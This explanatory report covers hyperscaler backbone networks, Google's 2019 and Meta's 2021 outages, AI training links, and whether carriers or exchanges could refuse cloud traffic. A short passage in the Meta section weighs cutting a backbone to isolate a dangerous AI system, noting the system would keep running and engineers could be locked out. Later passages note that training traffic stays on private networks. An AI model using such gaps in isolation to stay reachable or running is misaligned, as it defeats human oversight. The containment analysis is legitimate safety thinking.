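Google runs the programs that control its network on clusters of ordinary servers, and automated software moves or stops programs when a cluster needs maintenance. Three mistakes combined that day. Google had configured the network control programs to stop during maintenance and had made their clusters eligible for a rare type of maintenance event. The maintenance software also had a bug that let it stop clusters in several locations at once. At 11:45 a.m. Pacific time, maintenance began at one location, and the software also shut down network control programs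 at several others.

The switches and routers kept following their last instructions, which engineers call failing static, but Google had designed the network to run this way only for a limited time. Within a few minutes, the BGP routes between the affected locations disappeared, which reduced the network's capacity. The affected regions stopped using more than half of their network capacity, according to Google Cloud's first statement about the outage. The remaining links couldn't carry all the traffic and became congested.

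In the earlier B4 tests, losing a controller caused no interruption because a standby copy was ready to take over. In June 2019, the maintenance software stopped every copy in several locations, leaving no standby.

| Time on June 2, 2019 (Pacific) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11:45 | Maintenance software stops the network control programs |
| 11:47–11:49 | Users begin to notice problems |
| 13:01 | Engineers have found the cause and stop the maintenance software |
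| 14:03 | Engineers begin sending out a rebuilt configuration |
| 15:19 | Network capacity starts to return |
| 16:10 | Full service resumes |

Google's engineers got an alert within two minutes but took more than an hour to find the cause. Their diagnostic tools had to share the congested network with other traffic. Their backup plans included sending engineers to secure facilities and lowering the priority of less urgent traffic. Even after they understood the problem, they couldn't just restart the control programs, because the affected locations had lost configuration data that the programs needed. Rebuilding the data and sending it out took much of the afternoon.

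The damage varied by region. One region in the eastern United States stayed reachable but lost up to a third of its packets in about the first half hour. Google's regions in Europe and Asia had no congestion of their own. Some Google services outside the cloud business also had problems because they couldn't move all their users to unaffected regions.

The June outage had a very different result from the simulation of Google without its large carriers, in which Google could still reach most networks. In the outage, Google kept its agreements with other networks but lost the routes between its own sites, which no carrier could have withdrawn.

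A month later, simultaneous physical damage to several fiber bundles disrupted the same eastern region that had lost up to a third of its packets in June. This time the control software was working, and Google Cloud rerouted some traffic until crews repaired the fiber the next day. It could only use the paths that were still intact, and customers still had problems in the meantime.

### One network, divided into shards

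After the June outage, Google promised to let its network run longer without the control programs and to make those programs save their configuration locally. It has since redesigned the whole network. Alimi, Balkanay and colleagues (2026), in *GGN*, describe how Google combined B2 and B4 into one software-defined network, the Google Global Network. They write that the older designs couldn't meet the demands of cloud computing and AI.

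Google built the core of the new network as several parallel networks, called shards. Koley and Singh (2026) write in *How we evolved Google's global and data center networks* that each shard has its own links, switches, control software and management system. If one shard fails, traffic moves automatically to the others. Google also isolates regions from one another, so that a fault in one is less likely to spread. A mistake like the one in June 2019 should then remove only part of the capacity between two sites, unless the software that manages the shards applies the same mistake to all of them.

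Google has also added a system called Protective ReRoute, which detects failures and moves traffic around them. Converge Digest, a trade publication, reports that the system cuts total outage minutes by up to 93%. That figure is a best case and covers failures of every kind, so it doesn't show how well the network would cope if a large carrier withdrew.

Koley and Singh report that the network now has more than 10 million kilometers of fiber on land and under the sea. It connects 43 cloud regions. They say traffic on Google's long-distance network grew tenfold between 2020 and 2025. Google Cloud's *Modern network for AI-era applications and workloads* gives a sevenfold increase in bandwidth for the same years. The figures may measure different things, since a network can carry more traffic by using its existing links more fully as well as by adding new ones.

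Part of the growth comes from AI. A single site often can't get enough electricity for all the computing Google wants to do, so Google spreads AI work over several campuses and connects them through its own network. A carrier that refused to exchange traffic with Google could make an AI service harder for some users to reach, but it wouldn't interrupt a training run split between two Google campuses, because the data passing between them never has to leave Google's network.

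The carrier might still own some of the fiber between those campuses. Google leases fiber from companies such as Verizon, and Koley and Singh don't say how much of the 10 million kilometers Google owns.

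## Meta's outage of October 2021

On October 4, 2021, Facebook, as Meta was then called, disconnected all of its data centers from one another and from the internet. The outage began with a routine maintenance command from inside the company, and it made Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp unavailable worldwide for about six hours. Google's outage in June 2019 was narrower, cutting off four of its cloud regions.

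### Two backbones and their planes

For about ten years, a single long-distance network linked Facebook's data centers to one another and to its users. Copies of photos and videos moved between data centers in large bursts, which could interfere with user traffic. Facebook's *Building Express Backbone*, from 2017, describes how the company separated the two. The older network, Classic Backbone, continued to carry traffic between data centers and PoPs, while a new network, Express Backbone, took over the traffic between data centers. Google divided its traffic between B2 and B4 in much the same way.

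Express Backbone consists of several parallel networks, called planes, each connecting all the data center regions. Facebook started with four planes and gave each an equal share of the traffic, so engineers could try new software on one plane and compare it with the others. Kwok and Vasilyev (2019) describe eight planes in *Express Backbone*.

A central controller uses traffic samples from routers to estimate how much data each pair of data centers is exchanging. It then chooses paths for each class of traffic, favoring short delays for urgent data and uncongested links for the rest. It also gives every path a backup that shares as little with it as possible.

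A program on the routers called Open/R tracks which links are working. When one fails, other software on the routers moves traffic to the backup paths, typically within a few hundred milliseconds. This gives the controller time to compute a better plan.

The planes also limit how far a mistake can spread. *Express Lane to Efficiency and Reliability*, a 2026 paper by Iqbal, Neganov and colleagues at Meta, contrasts this design, which a 2023 Meta paper described, with Google's. Google split each B4 site into separately controlled parts, so a failed controller affects only traffic crossing its part of the site. Each of Meta's controllers plans one plane across the whole world, so a failed controller affects only one of the eight planes. But separate planes don't protect against a command that reaches all of them at once.

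### Growth for AI

Express Backbone has grown substantially since the outage. According to Meta's *10X Backbone* (2025), the company had to bring its expansion plans forward from 2028 to 2024. It installed bigger routers and faster links, and it built fiber rings around some metro areas in advance so that new data centers could connect quickly. Korsbäck reported more than tenfold growth in a May 2026 talk, *Evolution of Meta's Edge and Backbone Networks*. The transcript from RIPE, the network operators' forum that hosted the talk, records that Meta had expanded some paths 192-fold in seven years. By then the network served 32 data center regions.

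Meta has also started building what it first called the AI Backbone, which joins nearby sites so that their chips can work together as one cluster. One pair of fibers between two sites can carry 64 signals of 800 gigabits per second each, or 51.2 terabits per second in total. Meta says the capacity between two sites is twice that of the global backbone it had spent ten years building.

Demand on Express Backbone has grown faster than Meta can add capacity, and Iqbal and colleagues found that splitting traffic equally between its planes wasted some of the existing capacity. In their example, seven planes can each carry 5 terabits per second, and the eighth, which has lost some equipment, can carry only 3. Together they could carry 38, but if every plane must take the same share, none can take more than 3 without overloading the eighth, so the network carries only 24. Turning off the eighth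 plane would raise the total to 35, because the other seven could then carry 5 each.

Meta's engineers fixed this by giving each plane a weight:

`traffic on plane i = total traffic × w_i / (w_1 + w_2 + … + w_8)`

Here *w_i* is the weight of plane *i*. If the seven healthy planes each have a weight of 1 and the damaged one 0.6, the network can carry all 38 terabits per second, with 5 on each healthy plane and 3 on the damaged one. After Meta introduced the weights in January 2024, its lowest class of traffic began to meet its 99% availability target consistently.

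The weights make the planes less independent, because changing one plane's share of traffic changes the load on all the others. Meta therefore lets only one controller update its weight at a time, and the controller first simulates the effect on important traffic. If the controllers repeatedly fail to find safe weights, the old weights expire and the network returns to splitting traffic equally among the planes.

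Meta also sped up its response to broken links. Traffic used to take up to 18 seconds to recover when a link failed completely, and up to 90 seconds when it lost only part of its capacity. Recovery now takes about 3 to 5 seconds or less in both cases, at least for high-priority traffic.

Meta plans its network to carry its most important traffic even after the worst single failure. But between June 2021 and July 2022, the number of occasions when another major failure could have interrupted that traffic rose tenfold. A fiber supplier that withdrew a major route at such a moment might have done real damage.

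### One maintenance command

Facebook's engineers often take part of the backbone out of service to repair fiber, add capacity or update a router. During one of these jobs on October 4, someone issued a command meant to measure the global backbone's available capacity. According to Facebook (2021), the command instead took down every connection in the backbone. Facebook had a tool to check such commands and block dangerous ones, but a bug kept it from stopping this one.

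The title of a talk by a member of Meta's reliability team, *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously* (Richard, 2022), gives a clue to what happened. Draining a router means moving traffic off it, usually so engineers can work on it. This does little harm when other routers can take over, but if every router is drained at once, the traffic has nowhere to go.

The exact command and the bug remain unknown. When Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, asked about the audit tool, a Facebook spokesperson had nothing to add to the company's post. ThousandEyes' *4 Reasons Facebook Went Down So Badly Last Week* suggests that central control had given the backbone a single point of failure. That seems right in that one command could reach the whole network, but Facebook hasn't said whether the command went through Express Backbone's traffic controller.

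The command must have disabled both Express Backbone and Classic Backbone, or something that both depended on, because the PoPs lost contact with the data centers. Losing Express Backbone alone would have stopped copying between data centers, but Classic Backbone could still have carried users' requests from the PoPs.

The loss of the backbone caused a second failure, in the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as facebook.com into the numerical addresses that routers use. Facebook runs its own name servers, the machines that give the official answers for its names, and keeps them at its PoPs. It had programmed them to withdraw their BGP routes if they couldn't reach the data centers. This is a sensible precaution when one site has a fault, because queries can go to a healthy site instead. On October 4, every site lost contact with the data centers, so the name servers withdrew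 their routes everywhere and nobody outside could reach them, although they were still running.

Facebook hasn't published the time of the command, but outside measurements show how quickly the effects spread. *Facebook suffers global outage* (Madory, 2021) uses traffic records from Kentik, a network-monitoring company. *Facebook Outage Analysis* (Medina, 2021) uses tests by ThousandEyes, another monitoring company. *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet* (Martinho and Strickx) uses records from Cloudflare, which runs a large public DNS service.

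| Time on October 4, 2021 (UTC) | What outsiders observed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 15:39 | Traffic to Facebook almost disappears | Madory |
| 15:39 | Facebook withdraws hundreds of routes, then restores most of them almost immediately | Medina |
| 15:50 | Cloudflare's DNS service can no longer find facebook.com | Martinho and Strickx |
| 21:00 | Facebook starts changing its routes again | Martinho and Strickx |
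| 21:20 | Cloudflare's DNS service can find facebook.com again | Martinho and Strickx |
| 22:45 | Most users can reach Facebook | Medina |

Facebook's name was missing from Cloudflare's DNS service for five and a half hours, and the whole disruption lasted about seven. Medina says DNS began to recover at about 22:20, an hour later than Cloudflare does. The earlier time is probably right, because ThousandEyes reported during the outage that DNS was fully restored by about 21:30.

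With one command, Facebook isolated its data centers on several continents within minutes. It didn't need any other company's consent, and a group of carriers would have taken much longer to agree to do the same. Facebook ruled out malicious activity in its first statement, which APNIC Labs' *Learning from Facebook’s Mistakes* reproduces. The command came through Facebook's own management system, to which a carrier would have had no access.

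### The backbone failed before the routes disappeared

Many accounts of the outage reverse the order of events and blame the withdrawn routes for disconnecting Facebook. On the evening of the outage, the security news site Krebs on Security (2021) said BGP changes had caused it. Three hours later the site added Facebook's first statement, which blamed changes to the backbone routers. In June 2022, F5's *BGP, DNS, and the Fragility of Our Critical Systems* still attributed the outage to "an errant command which dropped BGP advertisements".

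The withdrawn BGP routes are easy to mistake for the original failure. Other networks receive Facebook's BGP announcements, so they could detect the withdrawals within minutes, but they have no direct view of its backbone, where the failure began.

Even so, some outside evidence pointed to the backbone. Medina compared the routes held by Cogent, a large transit carrier, before and during the outage. The number of Facebook address blocks fell from 309 to 259, and nearly all the missing blocks contained name servers. If withdrawn routes had been the only problem, the addresses in the remaining blocks should still have worked.

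One of the remaining routes covered two of Facebook's four name server addresses, but a router at the edge of Facebook's network dropped the packets that followed it. This evidence is weaker because Medina thought at first that the route might never have been set up to carry name server traffic. The stronger evidence is that ThousandEyes' tests detected connection errors around the world just before DNS failed and for a while after it came back. This timing fits Facebook's explanation that the backbone went down first.

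The order matters because it determines what could have prevented the outage. Medina points out that Amazon used two outside companies to answer DNS queries for amazon.com. A similar arrangement might have kept Facebook's names working. But Beecher (2021) argues in *Better description of what happened*, a post to a mailing list for network operators, that it would have made no difference to users. They would have received the correct addresses but been unable to reach them, because the data centers were still cut off. Using outside name servers would also give the companies running them a way to make Facebook harder to find.

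For the same reason, other networks couldn't have ended the outage by restoring the missing routes. Their packets would have reached a PoP with no working connection to a data center.

### The slow return

The command caused the outage within minutes, but Facebook took hours to fix it. Its engineers normally manage the data centers remotely, but the outage had cut off that access, and their backup connection was down too. The loss of DNS also broke many of the internal tools they would have used to find the problem.

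Facebook had to send engineers to the data centers, where protections against intruders delayed them. The company says the buildings are hard to enter and the routers are hard to modify even with physical access. It still thought the protections were worth the delay, because it expected such outages to be rare. The same protections would presumably delay anyone who entered a data center without the company's help and tried to change its network.

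After restoring the backbone, the engineers brought services back gradually. Power use at individual data centers had dropped by tens of megawatts, and a sudden return of demand could have damaged electrical systems or overloaded the servers that hold copies of popular data.

The drop in power use shows that the outage reduced the work done inside the buildings, probably because the servers had no users to respond to. But the name servers kept running throughout, and a program that needed only the machines and data in its own building might have too. Cutting the backbone would keep a dangerous AI system from reaching the outside world but wouldn't turn it off. It could also lock out the engineers who would otherwise shut the system down remotely.

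If Meta cut only its global backbone, two nearby sites might still be able to work together over the AI Backbone's direct links. It is unclear from Meta's published descriptions whether a single command could now disable those links too.

Cutting off a popular service also affects other companies. When Facebook's apps couldn't connect, many kept retrying, and users kept reloading pages. Martinho and Strickx estimated that DNS services worldwide were handling 30 times as many queries as usual. Cloudflare handled the extra load with little delay, but a smaller provider might not have.

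In an emergency, an operator might need to isolate just one region. The 2021 outage provides little evidence of how well that would work, because the command took down every region at once. Facebook had practiced smaller shutdowns in exercises it calls storms, in which it takes a service, a data center or an entire region offline to test how the rest of its systems cope. Its engineers credited these exercises with helping them restore services safely in October. But the company didn't explain in its account whether a storm suddenly cuts a region's network links or first moves its users elsewhere, which would be a much gentler test. Facebook had never run a storm that simulated the loss of its whole backbone.

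## Microsoft's and Amazon's networks

Meta's backbone mostly carries data for Meta's own apps. Microsoft and Amazon also rent out computing, so they have to decide how far to carry their customers' traffic. Microsoft normally keeps that traffic on its own backbone until it is near the user. Amazon normally leaves more of the trip to other networks, at least for requests coming in, and charges customers who want to have its backbone carry that traffic instead.

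### From two Microsoft backbones to one

Like Google and Facebook, Microsoft used to run two long-distance networks. CORE carried internet traffic, and SWAN (software-driven wide area network) carried traffic between data centers. Microsoft's researchers began work on SWAN in 2012, when its cloud business, Azure, was growing very fast. According to Microsoft's *Born in the research lab a decade ago*, existing backbones divided capacity without coordinating with the applications that used it. A storage backup that could wait until night might compete with an urgent database query.

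SWAN's central software controlled how much traffic each application could send and how each switch forwarded it. Microsoft published the design in 2013, at the conference where Google presented B4, which works similarly. Google built its own switches, but Microsoft worked with the manufacturer Arista after running into problems with the OpenFlow switches then available.

Microsoft ran redundant copies of the central controllers in case any became unavailable. The original design had no protection against a bug that made every copy wrong at the same time, but Microsoft says it has since added some.

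Microsoft then merged SWAN and CORE, because running two different global networks was complicated and expensive (Krishnaswamy, Singh and colleagues, 2023, *OneWAN is better than two*). The merged network is ten times as large as SWAN, and its routing tables grew by a similar factor. Microsoft developed a new way of forwarding packets so that it could keep its existing equipment. It also linked several optimization programs together so that the central software could still plan the whole network's traffic within a few seconds.

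Microsoft now uses the same software to plan paths between its data centers and to the PoPs where other networks connect. If a carrier refused Microsoft's traffic at one PoP, the software should be able to reroute it across the backbone to another. But a mistake inside Microsoft can affect both kinds of traffic at once. In January 2023, a command meant to change one router's address disrupted Azure and other Microsoft services for more than five hours, according to BTW Media.

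Published figures for the size of Microsoft's network vary a lot. Converge Digest reported 275,000 miles of fiber and more than 2 petabits per second of long-distance capacity in 2025 (a petabit is a million gigabits). A Microsoft post on Azure networking gives more than 500,000 miles and more than 4 petabits per second. Growth probably explains some of the difference, because Microsoft has been building a separate network for AI.

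### A dedicated network for AI training

In November 2025, Microsoft announced an AI data center in Atlanta, its second with a design it calls Fairwater. The first is in Wisconsin, roughly 700 miles and five states away, according to GeekWire. A new long-distance optical network, the AI WAN, connects the two sites to each other and to Microsoft's older AI supercomputers. Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer* reports that the AI WAN doesn't carry general cloud traffic.

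Microsoft spread the training of large AI models over distant sites because no single place had enough land and electricity. This puts unusual demands on the network. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* explains that each chip works on a slice of the training data and then shares its results with all the others so they can update the model together. One slow connection can leave hundreds of thousands of expensive chips idle.

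Distance adds a delay that extra capacity cannot remove. Light travels through glass at about two thirds of its speed in a vacuum, so a signal takes 5 to 6 milliseconds to travel 700 miles in a straight line, and longer in practice because cables rarely run straight. Connections inside a building are far faster. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) says the company therefore separates traffic by its requirements, with different networks for chips in the same rack, chips at the same site and chips at different sites.

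Microsoft says it deployed 120,000 miles of fiber for the AI WAN, which increased its total mileage by more than 25% in a year. Its announcement *Infinite scale* calls all of this fiber new, but *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* says Microsoft had acquired some of the cables years earlier. 120,000 miles is about 170 times the distance between the two Fairwater sites. Network companies often count every strand in a cable separately, which may explain much of the difference.

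Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta began operating in October 2025. Microsoft didn't start up the equipment in its first Wisconsin building until April 2026, and declared it fully operational on June 23 (Microsoft, 2026). So the two sites probably couldn't share a large training run until several months after the announcement.

By mid-2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the Wisconsin site had as much computing power as 446,000 Nvidia H100 chips and could supply its computers with 369 megawatts. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI is a likely user, and expects the site to have about ten times as much computing power by the second quarter of 2028. Microsoft expects a second building there in 2028, according to Baxtel.

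Training traffic between Atlanta and Wisconsin stays on Microsoft's own network, just as traffic between Google's campuses stays on Google's. It doesn't pass through a carrier's routers or an internet exchange, so a carrier couldn't stop it by refusing Microsoft's packets, although the carrier might own some of the fiber it travels through.

A refusal could still cut off people who use the finished model, who reach it through their own access networks, and engineers at a company like OpenAI, who may supervise the training run from outside Microsoft's network. But the chips could keep training without either group.

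Mauldin (2026) reports in *Connecting the AI Revolution* that the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic, which rely on the hyperscalers for much of their computing, are also building private networks between their most important data centers. When traffic moves onto one of these networks, the hyperscaler, too, loses control of the traffic's routes.

### The Red Sea cuts of September 2025

On September 6, 2025, damage to several undersea cables in the Red Sea tested how well Microsoft's network could handle losing a major route. Fortune (2025) reported that the cause wasn't immediately clear.

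Microsoft uses the region to connect Europe with Asia. Its route from London to Tokyo, for example, reaches India along what Microsoft calls its "Trans-Arabia paths".

In its first Azure notice, preserved in IsDown's *Multiple subsea fiber cuts in the Red Sea impacting global communications* (2025), Microsoft warned of delays from 05:45 UTC for traffic that crossed the Middle East and started or ended in Asia or Europe. In a later notice, preserved in IsDown's *Increased network latency on traffic routes through the Middle East* (2025), Microsoft said that it had rerouted the traffic and that nothing had been interrupted. Traffic that didn't normally cross the Middle East was unaffected.

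Microsoft said the same day that it was no longer detecting problems with Azure (Barton, 2025, *Microsoft Says Azure Service Fine After Red Sea Cables Cut*). But IsDown's fuller copy of the notice about the new paths also included a warning that delays through the Middle East wouldn't fully return to normal in the near term. Both statements can be true because the connections were working but some packets had to travel farther.

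Microsoft gave no figures for the extra delay in its notices. Every additional 1,000 kilometers of fiber adds about 10 milliseconds to a round trip, so a 5,000-kilometer detour would add about 50 milliseconds. That might be noticeable in a video call but would hardly matter to an overnight backup.

Some carriers in the region fared worse than Azure. The Emirati companies du and Etisalat confirmed slower speeds and disruptions, and Techzine (2025) also listed problems in India, Pakistan, Kuwait and Saudi Arabia. Azure's notices covered only Microsoft's own network, so they are not fully comparable with the carriers' reports. A customer in Dubai with a slow home connection would have had trouble reaching Azure however well Microsoft rerouted its traffic.

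If a carrier switched off fiber that Microsoft leased on the same route, Microsoft would face the same problem. Microsoft says its backbone has enough spare paths to handle several failures at once. The September cuts support that claim for one badly damaged route, but they don't show how much spare capacity was left or what would have happened if Microsoft had lost a second route before ships repaired the first.

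Microsoft could also send some traffic over the public internet. *Saving Private WAN* (2024) compared the internet with Microsoft's backbone over 12 months, using about 3.5 million measurements a day from 241,000 cities to 21 Azure data centers. The internet was at least as fast as the backbone in parts of the world, especially Europe and North America. The researchers wanted to save money by moving some traffic for Teams, Microsoft's video-calling service, to the internet.

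Microsoft carries Azure traffic over its own network by default, but customers can choose to have it leave early through a transit provider, much as with Google's Standard Tier. This gives carriers back some of the control they lose when traffic stays on Microsoft's backbone.

### Amazon's early hand-off

The early hand-off that Arnold and colleagues described in 2020 covered traffic in both directions. It is still the default in 2026 for traffic entering Amazon's network.

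*A Guide to AWS Peering* (Shrestha 2026), a presentation by an AWS engineer, lists reasons for giving peers only regional routes, including to "Use Internet instead of Backbone" and to limit how far a fault can spread. According to AWS's *Peering and Interconnection*, a network that connects to Amazon in Denver or farther west receives routes to the western US regions, while one that connects in Chicago, Dallas or farther east receives routes to the eastern US and Canadian regions. In most of the Asia-Pacific area, peers receive routes only to regions in the country where they connect.

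Suppose a broadband provider peers with Amazon in Sydney, and one of its subscribers uses a service that runs on Amazon's cloud in Virginia. The provider can't send the subscriber's request over its Sydney link, because Amazon announces only its Australian regions there. It probably has to pay a carrier to take the request across the Pacific to Amazon's network near Virginia. If the service ran on Azure in Virginia, with Microsoft's default routing, the provider could hand the request to Microsoft in Sydney.

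It is less clear where replies leave Amazon's network. Regional routes limit what the Sydney provider can send to Amazon, but they don't stop Amazon from carrying a reply to Sydney on its backbone and handing it over there. According to an answer to isumatv's question *Where does outbound traffic exit the Amazon network?* on AWS's support forum, AWS generally does this, but traffic may leave earlier during maintenance or when a local exit has more room.

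An undated forum answer is weak evidence against a research paper, but Amazon could have changed its practice since 2020. That practice would also be much easier to change than the path of incoming requests, which a network can influence but not control, according to an AWS post on routing.

A connection works only if traffic gets through in both directions. Even if Amazon's backbone carried every reply across the Pacific, a carrier that dropped the requests on their way to Virginia could still make the service unusable for the Sydney subscriber.

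Amazon has plenty of other connections to use when one fails. Shrestha counts 175 internet exchanges and 189 shared buildings where Amazon can connect to other networks, although AWS's page lists only 98 exchanges. Dale (2025) writes in *No Packet Left Behind* that AWS's software fixes more than 96% of network events automatically, often by moving traffic elsewhere. But if the other links are already busy, taking a congested link out of service can make the congestion worse.

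Amazon moves incoming traffic off a link by withdrawing its routes there and relying on the neighboring network to stop using the link. Some neighbors set fixed routes and keep sending packets over the link anyway. Amazon's peering policy forbids this, even though following its route changes may force the neighbors' traffic onto a longer path.

### Paying to use Amazon's backbone

A customer who doesn't want to depend on the public internet between Sydney and Virginia can pay for Global Accelerator. AWS gives the customer's application addresses that it announces from many of its sites at once. The subscriber's request can then enter Amazon's network in Sydney and cross the Pacific on the backbone. Global Accelerator also sends requests to the nearest region where the customer has a working copy of the application.

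AWS charges $0.025 an hour for this, or $18 for a 30-day month, plus a fee for each gigabyte on top of the usual charge for data leaving its cloud. The Sydney provider still has to deliver the request to Amazon, but it no longer needs a carrier to take the request across the ocean.

Large organizations can instead use Direct Connect, a dedicated link between their own offices or data centers and AWS. AWS gives these customers routes to all its regions, which it doesn't give to ordinary peers. Another product, Cloud WAN, lets a customer manage one network that connects its offices with its machines in several AWS regions.

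Outside China, traffic between two AWS regions stays on Amazon's backbone without any of these services, and using the backbone can also be cheaper than using the internet. AWS re:Post's *How do I choose between VPC Peering, Transit Gateway, and Direct Connect* lists one common way of linking two regions at about $0.02 per gigabyte, compared with about $0.09 for an encrypted connection over the internet. Amazon's prices thus encourage customers to keep traffic between data centers off carriers' networks, though its default routing relies heavily on carriers to bring in users' requests.

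### Private links between rival clouds

Many companies use more than one cloud. A retailer might keep its sales records on AWS and run AI software on Google Cloud. Until recently, it had to either arrange its own private connection between them, which could take months, or send the data over the public internet.

On November 30, 2025, Amazon and Google announced a service that sets up a private link between their clouds within minutes. Enns and Kennedy (2025) explain in *AWS and Google Cloud collaborate to simplify multicloud networking* that the companies build the physical connections in advance and customers reserve capacity on them. Amazon and Google also published the technical specification so that other cloud companies could join.

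AWS made the Google link generally available in April (AWS, 2026). In May, it added a free link of 500 megabits per second, enough to move a terabyte in about four and a half hours. By the end of August, according to AWS, Oracle's cloud had joined fully and Azure had joined in preview, in four AWS regions in the United States, Australia and Germany. The Azure link is free during the preview, according to *Microsoft and AWS launch a managed multicloud interconnect* (de Looper, 2026). Microsoft plans to offer speeds of up to 100 gigabits per second when the link leaves preview, and expects customers to use it for AI systems that need data from both clouds.

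Each customer's link has four separate paths between the two clouds, spread across more than one building. AWS says traffic will keep flowing even if one router is down for maintenance and two other paths fail, or if a whole building is lost. The companies also encrypt the data between their edge routers.

These links take less business from transit carriers than the announcements might suggest, because the large clouds were already exchanging traffic directly. For *A First Comparative Characterization of Multi-cloud Connectivity in Today's Internet*, Yeganeh, Durairajan and colleagues rented machines from Amazon, Microsoft and Google in California and Virginia in spring 2019 and traced the paths between them for about a month. When the clouds chose the route, they found no transit providers on the paths. Fewer than 4% of the paths crossed an internet exchange, and those ran from Azure to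 an Amazon region on the other side of the country. The study covered only two places in the United States, so clouds elsewhere may have relied on carriers more.

Specialists that sold private connections between clouds are the companies most likely to lose business. In the 2019 study, they charged roughly $300 to $700 a month for a one-gigabit-per-second link to a single cloud, and their connections had longer and less predictable delays than the clouds' own.

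Carriers may keep connecting customers' offices. Microsoft hopes they will adopt the same specification for those links, and AWS already sells a similar service for reaching customers' own sites. But the only outside company that can now refuse traffic between clouds is the other cloud provider. Either Amazon or Microsoft could close a link between AWS and Azure without asking any carrier.

### Which traffic an outside refusal would reach first

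| Traffic | Whose cooperation it needs, besides the cloud company's |
|---|---|
| Request from a distant user to AWS, by default | The user's access network and usually a long-distance carrier |
| Request from a distant user to Azure, when the customer has chosen internet routing | The user's access network and usually a long-distance carrier |
| Request to Azure by default, or to AWS through Global Accelerator | The user's access network, and sometimes a carrier near the user |
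| Data sent between AWS and Azure over a private link | The other cloud company |
| Data sent between two data centers of the same company, including AI training traffic | No other network |

A carrier that refused to deliver packets would disrupt Amazon's ordinary customer traffic first. If the Sydney provider bought transit from only one carrier, and that carrier stopped delivering packets to Amazon, the provider's subscribers would lose the service in Virginia. They could still reach services in Amazon's Australian regions over the provider's direct link to Amazon. With Azure's default routing, they could reach services in both countries through the provider's link to Microsoft in Sydney.

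Most sizable providers buy from more than one carrier, and Amazon had 20 transit providers in 2020. If one carrier refused to carry Amazon's traffic, the traffic would be more likely to slow than to stop. The Sydney provider has more control over its own subscribers' traffic than any distant carrier does, because it can refuse their requests to either cloud.

Amazon's reliance on other networks also helps if its backbone fails. Requests could still reach each region over the internet, and replies could leave the same way, as long as the region's own connections were working. By default, Microsoft brings requests into PoPs that may be thousands of miles from the data center, and they would be stuck there without the backbone, as happened to Facebook's users in 2021. Because Amazon's regions have their own internet connections, Amazon couldn't isolate one just by cutting it off from the backbone.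 It would also have to withdraw the region's routes from nearby peers and transit providers.

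## What internet exchanges still carry

Many of the networks that send traffic to the hyperscalers connect to them at internet exchanges. An exchange operator is an outside company or association, so it could disconnect a hyperscaler's port on its switch without the hyperscaler's help. The effect would depend on how much traffic crosses that switch rather than other links, including private cables in the same building.

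### The switch, the building and the private cables

An exchange's switch joins its members' routers into one local network, on which each router has its own address. To peer, two members open a BGP session between their routers across the switch. The routers choose the routes, and the switch only delivers each packet to the port of the router that the sender has picked.

Members can instead get each other's routes from the exchange's route server, but their packets still go straight across the switch to each other. At AMS-IX, the big Amsterdam exchange, 677 of 843 members used the route server in May 2026, according to the Internet Society's *Amsterdam Internet Exchange*.

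People often call the building an exchange too, although a data center company usually owns it and rents space to the exchange and to many networks. Some of those networks connect directly through private cables that bypass the exchange's switch. Research sometimes groups these private connections with exchanges. *Open Connect Everywhere* (Böttger, Cuadrado and colleagues, 2018) reports that 51% of Netflix's video servers were at exchanges, but the count includes private peering sites because Netflix gives both the same label.

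| Part | Who usually runs it | What stops if it shuts down | What keeps working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route server | Exchange operator | Peering arranged through it | Two-party sessions across the switch, and private cables |
| Switch | Exchange operator | All peering across it | Private cables |
| Building | Data center company | The switches and private cables inside it | Connections in other buildings |

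Suppose a small broadband provider reaches Microsoft only through an exchange's route server, while a large mobile operator has a private cable to Microsoft in the same building. If the exchange disconnected Microsoft's port, the small provider would have to send its Microsoft traffic through a transit carrier, but the mobile operator's customers would not notice. If the whole building lost power, both would need another path.

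Many exchanges spread their switches over several buildings, and some run more than one set. Netnod, which runs exchanges in Sweden, told Luciani and Souter (*Peering market at a glance*, 2026) that it builds them around two separate sets of switches. A fault in one set should leave the other working.

### Microsoft's many small peers

Microsoft gave Arnold and colleagues an unusual look at how a hyperscaler divides its traffic. In 2020, Microsoft had roughly ten times as many peers through route servers as it had direct peers, but they report that the direct peers handled 82% of its internet traffic and the route-server peers only 18%. Microsoft preferred direct peering because it offered more capacity and reliability.

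Exchanges carried 18% of the traffic plus an unknown part of the 82% classed as "direct", because that category includes both private cables and two-party sessions across an exchange's switch. If a quarter of the direct traffic crossed exchange switches, for example, the exchange share would be about 38%.

The two figures also add up to 100%, which leaves no share for the transit that Microsoft bought. They probably cover only peering traffic, in which case 18% is a minimum for the exchanges' share of peering, not of all the traffic Microsoft sent.

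Even so, the split shows that the number of peers is a poor measure of traffic. If every exchange had turned off its route servers in 2020, Microsoft could have lost its direct routes to most of its peers, but less than a fifth of its peering traffic would have needed another path.

### Google stops adding exchange peers

Google used to peer with almost anyone at an exchange, but it has withdrawn in stages. It first left exchanges that it could reach only through a remote connection, and it stopped using route servers. In early 2025, it stopped accepting new peers at exchanges altogether. Bhatia (2025), in *Change in Google's peering policy*, dates that change to between February 14 and March 6.

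Google now wants private interconnects of 100 gigabits per second (Gbps), and only with networks that exchange more than 10 Gbps of traffic with it. It also asks for at least two separate connections in the same metropolitan area, according to Google Cloud's *Direct Peering overview*. Networks with less traffic have to reach Google through a third party.

Schwartz, who manages Google's peering products, explains the reasons in *Inside Google Peering* (2025). Ten years earlier, Google mainly wanted to deliver fast-growing YouTube traffic as widely and cheaply as possible. Now its cloud customers want delays to be short and consistent. Sudden bursts of traffic to services such as Google Drive often filled Google's ports at exchanges, which slowed every network that shared those ports. Route servers made this worse by spreading Google's routes to many more networks, which then sent Google more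 traffic.

Bhatia, a network engineer, is only partly convinced. One of Schwartz's examples of congestion came from NSW-IX, an exchange in New South Wales, Australia. When Bhatia checked, Google's port there had a capacity of just 20 Gbps, while at least 24 other members had more than 100 Gbps. A bigger port might have fixed the congestion. Bhatia suspects that money matters too, because small peers take up engineers' time and bring Google little traffic.

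The future of Google's existing exchange peers is less clear. In September 2025 Schwartz said that Google would keep their sessions. But in an undated notice, *Google's Peering Policy Is Changing*, the Indian exchange operator Extreme IX warns that Google will soon end all its two-party sessions across exchanges. The notice may reflect a later decision, or Extreme IX may have misread the policy.

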